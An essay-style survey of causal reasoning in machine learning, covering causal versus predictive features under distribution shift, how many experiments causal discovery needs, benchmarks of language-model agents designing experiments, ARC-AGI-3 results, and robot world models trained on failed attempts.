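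Reddy and colleagues develop the explanation based on unmeasured confounders. In their example, a state's economic policy affects both household income and whether a family receives food stamps, but the data do not record the policy. When the policy differs between states, so does the relationship between income and food stamps. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by standing in for the missing cause. This fits some of Nastl and Hardt's results. When they removed a feature describing how each person is related to the head of the household, predictions of who receives food stamps became less accurate in new regions. That feature may reflect living conditions that the survey doesn't otherwise measure.

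The direct evidence of hidden confounders in these datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known, and took the positive values as a sign of hidden confounding. The estimate is about 2 for seven of the eight datasets. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, so these estimates cannot be right. They asked the language model GPT-4o for a list of possible confounders.

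### The cost of leaving a feature out

Causal models would be at some disadvantage even without a shift, because they leave out features that help predict the outcome. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, studied which features a predictor needs when conditions stay the same. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other feature adds any information about the outcome. In the example above, the boundary of Y is X and W together. A modeller who uses this causal concept to choose features therefore keeps the effects that a purely causal predictor discards.

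Wan and colleagues created 3,450 artificial tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples. Because they had generated the data, they could give a model exactly the right boundary. This reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and by 12% for TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It made little difference to methods that already select features, reducing the error by 4% for XGBoost.

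Finding the boundary from data was harder. One standard program completed only 9% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. Grow-Shrink, the most reliable of the three programs tested, handled 200 features. At that size, its boundaries improved ridge regression on 99% of tasks but TabPFN on only 37%.

The programs often missed features that belonged in the boundary, and Wan and colleagues found that a missing feature costs more than a superfluous one. For linear regression, the extra error from estimating F coefficients with n examples is

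σ²F / (n − F − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 200 features and 1,000 examples, that is a quarter of σ². With 25 features, as in the diabetes task, and 40,000 examples, it is 0.06%. Superfluous features are therefore almost free in a large dataset with few columns, which describes many of the tasks that Nastl and Hardt used. Leaving out a useful feature costs the same however many examples there are. Without W, the error in the example doubles from 0.5 to 1, and no amount of data on X brings it down. A strict list of certain causes is bound to leave out useful features, so it pays this price in every domain.

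This study cannot show which features survive a shift, because the training and test data always came from the same causal model. *CAFE* (2026) does test shifts, using a system in which an approximate causal graph helps construct new features instead of filtering out existing ones. On US census data, the system kept 91% to 95% of its original performance when the test data came from other states or a later year. A rival program that constructed features from correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three shifts. So causal knowledge may help on data much like Nastl and Hardt's, provided that using it does not mean discarding most of the features.

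### A theorem that calls causal grounding necessary

In May 2026, Fokoué drew a much stronger conclusion from the theory. According to his "Statistical Necessity Theorem", any predictor that uses spurious features must do worse than the causal predictor in some environment, while the causal predictor does equally well everywhere. He concludes that trustworthy AI needs causal methods, and recommends IRM as the remedy for distribution shift.

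Much of the theorem follows from its definitions. Spurious features are defined as those whose relationship with the outcome changes in some environment, and the proof treats any feature whose relationship never changes as causal. A symptom that is equally informative everywhere would therefore count as causal, even though it doesn't cause the outcome. So the theorem can't be used to predict whether the symptoms in a real table will remain informative.

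The claim about spurious features is also false without a further assumption about how large the changes are. Suppose the blood reading W is too high by an amount between 0 and 1, depending on the laboratory. Its relationship with Y changes, so it is spurious by Fokoué's definition. But the predictor that uses W has an error of at most 0.75, while the causal predictor has an error of 1 in every laboratory. The proof concludes that the predictor does worse because the relationship has changed, but it does not account for how much the feature helped before the change.

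Fokoué supports the theorem with simulations of the largest possible changes. In one, a spurious feature's correlation with the outcome reversed, and an ordinary predictor's error rose to about 18 times its training error, while the causal predictor's rose to 1.06 times. However, the causal predictor had an extra input, a direct cause of the outcome, that the ordinary one lacked. In another, a colour agreed with the correct label in 98% of the training examples and 2% of the test examples. An ordinarily trained predictor scored 14%, and one restricted to shape scored about 85%. This second comparison fairly shows the effect of a complete reversal. Neither simulation includes IRM or uses real data.

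### Average shift and worst-case shift

Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy under shifts that had actually occurred, such as the difference between one group of states and another. Fokoué's theorem concerns the worst environment in a set that may contain anything. The same two predictors can rank differently depending on which of these targets a developer chooses.

Suppose a company sells the toxin model from the example to ten hospitals. Nine have accurate instruments, and the tenth has one that reads 4 too high. The predictor that uses W has an error of 0.5 in the first nine hospitals and 4.5 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. The causal predictor has an error of 1 in all ten. A benchmark that pools the hospitals would therefore rank the predictor that uses W higher, even though it is far worse for patients in the tenth hospital.

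If the company knows that no instrument is off by more than 4, it has a third option. The safest weight on W is then 1/18 instead of 1/2. This predictor's average error is also 0.9, but its worst error is only 0.94. To find this weight, the company needs to estimate how far the reading might shift, and it cannot do that from a dataset in which the shift was small. If an instrument turned out to be off by 20, this predictor's error would be 2.1, more than twice that of the causal predictor.

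A few labelled examples from the new domain can replace some of this foresight. Kostin and colleagues study a developer who has such examples and several candidate sets of features. They prove that, for linear models, the developer can exploit the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(m)/n, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of new examples. No method can do so reliably when the differences are smaller. Causal knowledge, even if incomplete, therefore helps most when the shift is large, because large shifts produce large differences in error. But the developer must first observe some outcomes in the new domain, and in medicine some of those may be deaths.

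Choosing causes as inputs is only one use of causal knowledge, and it would not have corrected the pneumonia rule. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a model limited to causal features would still include it. The model also needs information about the treatment to predict what happens when a hospital stops sending asthma patients to intensive care. Nastl and Hardt say causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital.

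For safety, the worst case matters most when a single failure does lasting harm or when an opponent can choose the shift, as in the attacks on Go programs described later. An opponent who controlled the instrument's error, for example, would raise it above 1.41.

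## Agents that run their own experiments

Nastl and Hardt had to judge which features were causes because they couldn't change the education or income of the people in their surveys. An agent that is able to act can also intervene to test what causes what. How much it learns depends on which experiments it picks and what it concludes from the results.

### What one experiment can settle

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a clinic has records of its patients' sleep, stress and headaches. People who sleep badly tend to have more stress and more headaches. But among people with equal stress, bad sleepers have no more headaches than good ones. Three causal graphs fit this pattern equally well, and they predict different results when the clinic intervenes:

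| True graph | The clinic lowers stress | The clinic improves sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sleep → stress → headaches | Fewer headaches, same sleep | Less stress, fewer headaches |
| Headaches → stress → bad sleep | Better sleep, same headaches | No other change |
| Stress → bad sleep, stress → headaches | Better sleep, fewer headaches | No other change |

An experiment on stress identifies the right graph whichever it is. An experiment on sleep may leave two candidates.

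Graphs are called Markov equivalent if they cannot be told apart by observation. They link the same pairs of variables and include the same cases of two unlinked variables causing a third. The records do rule out a graph in which bad sleep and headaches each cause stress, because sleep and headaches would be unrelated overall and related only among people with equal stress.

Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 groups of equivalent graphs. The largest group contains the six graphs that link every pair of variables, and one experiment may not be enough to tell them apart. If bad sleep causes both stress and headaches, an experiment on sleep will show that, but not whether stress causes headaches or the reverse.

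### How many experiments are enough

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments identify any causal graph. They considered each pair of variables. If an experimenter randomises one variable and the other responds directly, the arrow runs from the randomised variable to the other. If the other does not respond, either there is no arrow or it runs the other way, since randomising a variable cuts it off from its own causes. A further test, which leaves both variables alone or randomises the other one, distinguishes these two cases.

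An experimenter who randomises one variable at a time needs at most N − 1 experiments to work out how N variables affect one another. In the worst case, no strategy can manage with fewer, even if it adapts to earlier results. Randomising several variables at once is much faster. With eight variables, the experimenter can randomise four, then two from each half, then one from each remaining pair. For any two variables, at least one of these three experiments randomises one and not the other. A fourth experiment, in which the experimenter only observes, shows which pairs are linked, so the total is four instead of seven. In general, this method takes log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, so 1,000 variables need 10 instead of 999.

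A laboratory that can change only k variables at a time, with k below N/2, needs

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k)

experiments. For 16 variables, that is seven if it can change four at once, compared with 15 if it can change one and five if there is no limit.

These bounds assume that the variables have no unmeasured common causes and no feedback loops, and that each experiment yields enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. The bounds are on the number of experiments, and each experiment in a clinic might need thousands of patients.

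### Choosing the most informative experiment

An agent that already considers some graphs more likely than others can often finish sooner. Eberhardt and colleagues credit Murphy, and independently Tong and Koller, with asking in 2001 which intervention would be most informative given a probability for each graph. The usual measure is the expected information gain,

IG = H(π) − Σ P(r) H(π|r), summed over the possible results r,

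where π is the set of probabilities and H is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the clinic considers its three graphs equally likely, H is log₂(3), or 1.58 bits. An experiment on stress removes all of this uncertainty. An experiment on sleep has a two-thirds chance of leaving two equally likely graphs, which is one bit, so its expected gain is 1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits. The clinic should therefore start with stress.

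The calculation takes a lot of computation with many variables, because the number of possible graphs grows very quickly. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) instead trains a policy to choose experiments. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, proposes four interventions and is trained to prefer the most useful one to the least useful. On systems with five variables, the median remaining error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method based on expected information gain. However, ACE must be given the graph in advance and learns only how each variable responds to its causes. It also rates the four proposals by drawing data from the real system for each, so a laboratory would have to run all four experiments.

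### People who explored and people who watched

If experiments help only because they produce better data, someone who watches them should learn as much as the person who runs them. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 306 adults in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Participants had to work out which of four objects could switch on a machine, and whether the machine needed all of those objects together (the AND rule) or any one of them (the OR rule). There were 32 possible explanations.

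The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 102, and gave half of each group a machine with the AND rule:

- **Explorers** tested whatever combinations they liked and decided when to stop.
- **Observers** each watched the tests and results of one explorer.
- **Proposers** chose tests, but received the results of a matched explorer's tests instead of their own.

Under the AND rule, 69% of explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. 82% of explorers, 69% of observers and 57% of proposers chose correctly between the two rules. Explorers also did best under the OR rule, but the task was easier and all groups did better.

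Explorers and observers had the same evidence, so the difference between them must come from running the tests. Samiei and colleagues suggest that explorers could test the explanation they had in mind, while observers saw the results of tests someone else had chosen. Observers may also have paid less attention, which the study does not rule out. The proposers' result is harder to interpret, because someone who proposed testing objects 1 and 2 might have received the result for objects 3 and 4. If they mistook it for the result of their own test, they had false evidence and would have done badly no matter how much planning helped them.

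Six language models also took the explorer's role, with 24 trials for each rule. The table gives the share of trials in which they found both the right objects and the right rule:

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human explorers | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 46% |

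GPT-5 did better than the average explorer. The paper emphasises that models fall short of the top human performers under the AND rule, but it defines top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Because the models never watched anyone else's tests, these results do not show whether running their own tests helped them.

### Whether language models gain from acting

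Lampinen and colleagues had already shown that a network can learn to experiment by copying an expert. Several 2026 benchmarks test how language models plan their own experiments on a hidden causal system, usually on a limited budget.

In *CausaLab*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an agent receives measurements of crystals, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and predicts the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. It must also state the causal graph. The graph's F1 score combines precision (the share of the agent's arrows that are right) with recall (the share of the true arrows that it found). The models tested were GPT-5.2 at high effort, GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3.5 with and without extended reasoning.

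In tests with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it used measurements alone, but its causal graphs scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it used a mixture of measurements and experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% but its graphs scored 0.80, so experimenting taught it more about the causes.

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a well-designed series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. This partly resembles the result for human observers, who also learned less about the causes from experiments they had not chosen. Many of the agents' failures came from stopping too soon. Failed runs left about half the experiments unused and ended with theories that contradicted the agent's own data. Asking the agent to check its theory against the data before answering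 raised its accuracy with four variables from 48% to 60%.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, found no such benefit from acting. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 48 systems of four to seven variables, with at most two experiments more than the minimum needed. For comparison, they ran the PC algorithm, which Nastl and Hardt had also tried, and added a simple rule for experiments. The rule intervenes on the variable with the most undecided links and checks which of its neighbours respond. The figures below are F1 scores for directed arrows, as percentages:

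| | Observation only | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs | 23.6% | – |

Experiments tripled the score of the classical PC algorithm, which leaves an arrow undirected when the observations don't settle its direction. They barely changed the language models' scores, and Sonnet's small drop may be due to chance. However, Sonnet beat the PC algorithm on the two levels with the least data, by 36.9% to 30.7% and by 31.9% to 15.2%.

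These results need to be read with caution because random graphs also score fairly well. In a typical system with five variables, six of the ten possible pairs are linked, so a program that draws arrows without looking at any data gets many of them right. GPT-5.4 did no better than such a program. With sparser graphs, the random score falls to 16.9%. Deb and colleagues therefore call their results a "benchmark audit and calibration report" and plan to recalibrate the test before drawing stronger conclusions about language models.

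### Experiments that isolate one cause

An agent may run many experiments and still compare the wrong things. If bad sleep causes headaches only by causing stress, then improving sleep will reduce headaches, even though sleep is not a direct cause. To test whether sleep is a direct cause, the clinic has to change sleep while holding stress fixed.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names, and they paid for each observation and experiment. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when the experiments let the other variables respond. When it chose its own experiments, it rarely ran controlled ones.

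The full study covers 6,727 runs with 13 model configurations:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended reasoning, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra
- **Google:** Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview
- **Others:** DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max

Liu and colleagues traced wrong answers to the point where the agent's evidence fell short. They attributed 94.4% of these errors in systems with linear effects, and 84.5% in nonlinear systems, to experimental design rather than the interpretation of results. In the linear systems, the most common fault was that the agent had never experimented on the variable in question.

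The 94.4% figure has two weaknesses. Most of the errors behind it came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models. The figure also counts only evidence from experiments, although the agents collected observations too. The benchmark has no hidden common causes, so a suitable statistical analysis of observations can find the direct causes without experiments. When the researchers ran this analysis on the agents' own data and gave the agents credit wherever it found the direct causes, the share fell from 94.0% to 31.3% (the starting figure differs slightly because some runs lacked raw data). The agents never ran the analysis themselves, so many of their failures could be attributed either to poor experiments or to poor use of data they already had.

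A budget 125 times larger raised Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables, but only 15% of its runs included a controlled experiment. Limiting how much data it could buy at once raised the share of runs with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and the success rate from 21% to 64%. Written instructions also led three weaker models to run controlled experiments, but those models succeeded in only 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran such experiments without being told to and succeeded in 100% of cases.

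### Repairing a system that has gone wrong

GPT-6 Astra did much worse on a more realistic task. In the main part of *ACED*, by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), the output of a simulated greenhouse, hospital ward or other system has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will restore it. The descriptions sound realistic, but the researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge of greenhouses helps little. Some systems have hidden causes, filtered records, or a control that improves the reported output without improving the real one.

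An agent passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation of the causes is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored lower than the two GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the six open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick) averaged about 4% or less.

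Because the simulator can evaluate every experiment as if it were the agent's final answer, Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. These are the shares from each model's first run:

| | Tested a useful control on its own | Tried a working repair | Also explained the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 17% |
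| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT models usually found a useful control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the repair needed. Agents usually recognised a working repair once they had tried it, and recommended it 95% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those in which a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

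A simple program repaired 51% of the systems, close to the 53% average of the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tested them in that order, and based its decision on the test results rather than the correlations. However, it was poor at explaining the causes and failed on the same two kinds of system as the agents.

### Asking a model instead of the world

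Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that agents which intervene have a basic advantage. They consider models that receive a written list of correlations and have to judge a causal claim. The descriptions of two different graphs may be almost identical. For a certain class of predictors, the difference in score between two answers is at most

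Bκ√(2δ),

where B limits the size of the predictor's weights, κ limits the size of its features, and δ measures how much the two cases differ. As δ approaches zero, the predictor can no longer separate them. The result applies to networks whose internal features hardly change during training, and the paper leaves open whether networks that learn new features could escape it.

Their remedy has a language model propose up to eight graphs. A program then picks a question, such as "does C change if we set A?", that has the highest expected information gain, and updates the probability of each graph after the answer. On the Corr2Cause benchmark, this raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 (out of 100) and that of the much smaller LLaMA-7B from 26.8 to 72.6.

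But the same language model answers the questions, and nobody intervenes on anything. The method can help a model reason in smaller steps, but it cannot supply facts that are missing from the description. For example, the paper wrongly says that a chain, A → B → C, is not Markov equivalent to a fork in which B causes both A and C. The clinic's first and third graphs show that they are equivalent. A real experiment would separate them, but a model that has read only the correlations would have to guess the result. The gains are therefore evidence that asking better questions helps, but they don't show the value of intervening.

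### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes another kind of test, in which the agent's actions do have real consequences, though only in a game. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a program pressing keys at random could not complete any level after the introductory one within a million steps. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores badly.

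People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%. A few months earlier, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had reported that a systematic exploration method far outperformed the language models of the time.

Progress since then has been very fast. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it became the first to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra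 faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Developers outside the largest companies have also made progress. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of a separate competition for open-source systems that run offline scored 72.56%.

### Why the results differ

These scores show that AI agents can now discover unfamiliar rules by acting, often as efficiently as people. Within months, they refuted any conclusion from the March results that language models could not learn this way. But they do not show that the same agents can find causes in a clinic or a greenhouse.

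The contrast is partly due to the models' ages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are older than the models that did well on the games, and none of the causal benchmarks included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models also do better on some of these benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on one but passed only 43% of the repair tasks, so age can't fully explain the contrast.

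The tasks also differ in how clearly they show cause and effect. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen changes only after the player acts, so any change results from the player's move or the game's response to it. Some games also let the player undo a move. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan, but doesn't need a control group. In the repair tasks, each experiment returns noisy data on 400 units, and the reported output may be misleading. An agent can be excellent at games like those in ARC-AGI-3 without knowing how to isolate a cause in the repair tasks.

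Scores also depend on the memory and software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's score on the games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize used OpenAI's setup instead of its own (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In the repair tasks, the standard test shows an agent only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. A low score on either test may therefore reflect poor record-keeping more than poor causal reasoning.

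It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond games of this type. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes evidence that the model writes down compact symbolic descriptions of each game's rules, but says the key question is how robust this ability is. Practice might explain some of the progress. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers had already trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. The new test uses private games to make this harder, but a model could still benefit from practising on similar ones.

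Researchers could narrow down the explanation by changing the games one feature at a time, first adding random changes to the screen and then a hidden cause that moves several objects at once. They could also give every model its full history. If scores did not fall, the agents' weakness in the repair tasks would probably have another cause, such as difficulty finding doses and combinations. If scores fell mainly when the hidden cause was added, the agents would have learned to explore without learning to control for confounding.

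## Robots trained on their failed attempts

A failed trajectory is a recorded attempt that did not reach the goal, and it shows what happens after a wrong action. Developers still train robots mostly on successful demonstrations, so a robot's world model, which predicts the results of an action, may predict success whatever the robot does.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found this problem in four released models from two families. Developers use such models to compare policies, plan movements and generate extra training data, so the models need to distinguish good actions from bad ones. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, the model Cosmos Policy scored how well each action would turn out, with a score above 0.5 predicting success. Successful actions averaged 0.603 and failing ones 0.601, and 79% of the failing actions scored above 0.5, a share the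 paper calls optimism. On a physical robot arm, another model's predictions looked more like success than failure for 65 of 71 failed attempts to move a cup.

### Why a model can ignore the action

In most demonstrations, each situation comes with only one action. Suppose that every recorded robot closes its gripper before it lifts a cup. A model trained on these recordings can learn to predict that the cup will rise whenever the gripper is around it, even if the gripper stays open. More generally, let π(x) be the action that the demonstrator took in situation x, and let f(x, a) be a model that uses both the situation and the action. The model h(x) = f(x, π(x)) uses only the situation, but it makes the same prediction as f for every recorded example, so its training error is the same. This resembles the causal confusion of the driving network that relied on the brake light.

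When one action succeeds and another fails in the same situation, a model must use the action to predict both outcomes well. A model that ignores the action can do no better than give both a 50% chance of success. Its total error on the pair, measured by the usual log loss, is 2 log 2, or 1.39. A model that gives the successful action a 90% chance and the failed one 10% has a total error of 0.21.

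The argument shows that a model can fit the data while ignoring actions, but not that training will produce such a model. It also simplifies the data behind Cosmos Policy, which included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records. When Xu and colleagues repeated those failures more often in training, optimism stayed at 78%, so failures alone were evidently not enough to reduce it.

### Failures made from successes

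Xu and colleagues created the missing comparisons by altering successful demonstrations. Each altered copy follows the original up to some point, then departs from it, for example by weakening the grip, tilting the wrist or letting go too early. They varied the severity of the changes. Many altered attempts still succeed, so they ran every copy, in simulation or on the robot, to see which ones failed. For LIBERO-Goal, this gave them 242 failures and 580 successes to add to the original training data. They did not change the model's design or its training objective.

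The failures are called counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms the ones on the physical robot are closer to interventions, because nobody can restore exactly the same starting conditions. A simulator can come much closer to replaying the same case with a different action.

The table compares a model trained further on the original data with one also trained on the altered demonstrations. The altered demonstrations all came from LIBERO-Goal. The AUC measures how well a model ranks successful actions above failing ones, and guessing would give 0.5.

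| Simulated tasks | Failing actions rated above 0.5 | AUC | Successful actions rated 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

The repair helped on two sets of tasks even though none of the altered demonstrations came from them. On LIBERO-10, the model showed little optimism before the repair, but only because it rated almost everything a failure. The 30% for LIBERO-Goal is the best (lowest) result from four training runs, which averaged 38%.

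On the physical arm, the model's predictions looked like success for 27 of 30 failing attempts with a cup before the repair, and for 10 of 30 after it. Three people also judged predicted videos for half of these attempts, without knowing which model had made them. They saw success in 8 of 15 videos from the unrepaired model and in none from the repaired one.

The kind of failure seemed to matter. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 altered demonstrations that failed with training on 140 new failures by the robot's own policy, keeping the successful data and the amount of training the same. Training on the altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average ratings of successful and failing actions. Training on the robot's own failures produced a gap of 0.014, because it lowered both ratings. But the test also used altered demonstrations, which favored the model trained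 on them.

Better predictions did not make the robot better at its tasks. Average success on the four sets was 96.6% with the repair and 96.8% without it. In another simulator, one repaired model opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, although longer training raised this to 26. Using the predictions to choose among several proposed actions brought no clear benefit either.

### Four uses of a failed attempt

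A developer who wants better behaviour, and not only better predictions, can use a failed attempt in at least four ways:

| Use | What the system learns from the failure | How this affects the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate it with a label | Which actions belong to attempts labelled "failure" | The instruction requests a "success" |
| Learn the dynamics | What each action leads to | The policy practises inside a world model |
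| Learn a value | Which actions brought the goal closer | The policy favours actions that bring it closer |
| Model the failures separately | Which actions are typical of failed attempts | The robot steers away from those actions |

Unlabelled failures can harm a policy trained by imitation, because it learns to repeat them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*, tested this on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. When they added 8,000 failed trajectories with noisy actions to the training data, the policy's success rate fell from 15.1% to 13.6%.

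The same trajectories are good evidence about physics, since a badly aimed push still shows how the block moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore used them to train a world model. The model compresses the change between two camera images into a short code, the "residual latent action", then learns to predict this code from the current image and the robot's planned actions. The cloned policy trains inside the world model by reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on how closely the predicted scene matches a recorded demonstration.

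With the extra failures, the best policy trained this way improved from a 20.5% success rate to 22.5%. These are the best results from 15 training runs, so luck probably inflates both. The average over the runs rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Each success rate comes from only 750 simulated episodes, so chance alone could also explain the cloned policy's small drop. The results are weak evidence that failures are more useful for learning dynamics than for imitation.

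Like Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that their world model sometimes predicted success after noisy actions. Training on failed trajectories made this less common. Such errors matter more when a policy trains inside the model, because the policy can learn to exploit them. When the researchers let the policy move far from the original clone, it did worse than the clone.

### Labels for whole attempts

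Labelling each recording as a success or failure might stop a robot that learns by imitation from repeating the failures. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated tasks with hidden traps, such as a transparent lid on a box or a key that turns only anticlockwise. They trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM, on successful recordings alone or on successes and failures together. In the mixed data, each instruction ended with "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure". During testing, the instruction always ended with "Outcome: success".

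The tests covered 62 task set-ups that had also supplied training data and 31 new ones. The robot had up to three attempts at each. The table shows how many it solved without and with the labelled failures:

| Model and training steps | Training set-ups, first attempt | Training set-ups, three attempts | New set-ups, first attempt | New set-ups, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | 9 → 2 | 14 → 5 | 2 → 3 | 5 → 3 |
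| π0.5, 50,000 steps | 6 → 4 | 13 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 7 → 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 11 → 3 | 14 → 6 | 5 → 0 | 6 → 1 |

The drop from 9 to 2 is among the largest, and the same model solved one more new set-up on its first attempt. Still, training on successes alone did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The comparison has an important confound. Xie and colleagues kept the total amount of training equal, so the models that trained on failures saw fewer successful examples. The failures may have done harm only by taking up training time. Adding them to the same number of successful examples would test this.

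Labels that cover a whole attempt may also cause problems. If a robot reaches for a cup and lifts it correctly but then drops it, the label marks all of these movements as failures.

### Judging one action at a time

A value function can separate the good actions in an attempt from the bad ones. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method from Physical Intelligence that uses one. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. An expert can also take over when the robot makes a mistake, and the correction becomes training data. Learning from these corrections is a form of DAgger, but Recap also learns from attempts that nobody corrected.

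From all these recordings, Recap trains a network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. The value V of a situation is this number with a minus sign. The advantage of an action compares the situation before it with the one N steps later:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before).

Physical Intelligence's announcement *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up part of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and later cannot insert it. Suppose that each step has a reward of −1 and that, just before the grasp, the robot is expected to need 100 more steps to finish. Ten steps later, it is expected to need 85 more after a good grasp and 130 more after a bad one. The good grasp has an advantage of −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, and the bad one has −10 − 130 + 100 = −40. The calculation therefore identifies the bad grasp as the mistake, even though the robot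 failed only when it tried to insert the part.

Recap then trains the policy to imitate every action, good or bad, with an extra input that marks whether the advantage was high. When the robot works, this input is always "high". Suppose that 30 of 100 recorded grasps came from the left, and 20 of these had a high advantage. Of the 70 from the right, only 14 did. An ordinary clone would grasp from the left 30% of the time. A policy set to "high" would do so 59% of the time, because 20 of the 34 high-advantage grasps came from the left. It can therefore do better than its training data, and it also learns from the bad grasps, because they lower the right side's share of good ones.

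On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. Amin (2026), the conference version of the paper, reports the same speed and failure figures.

These are the strongest practical results of any method here, but they do not show how much the failures contributed, because the last stage in the company's comparison of training stages adds expert corrections, successful attempts and failed attempts at once.

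### Steering away from failure

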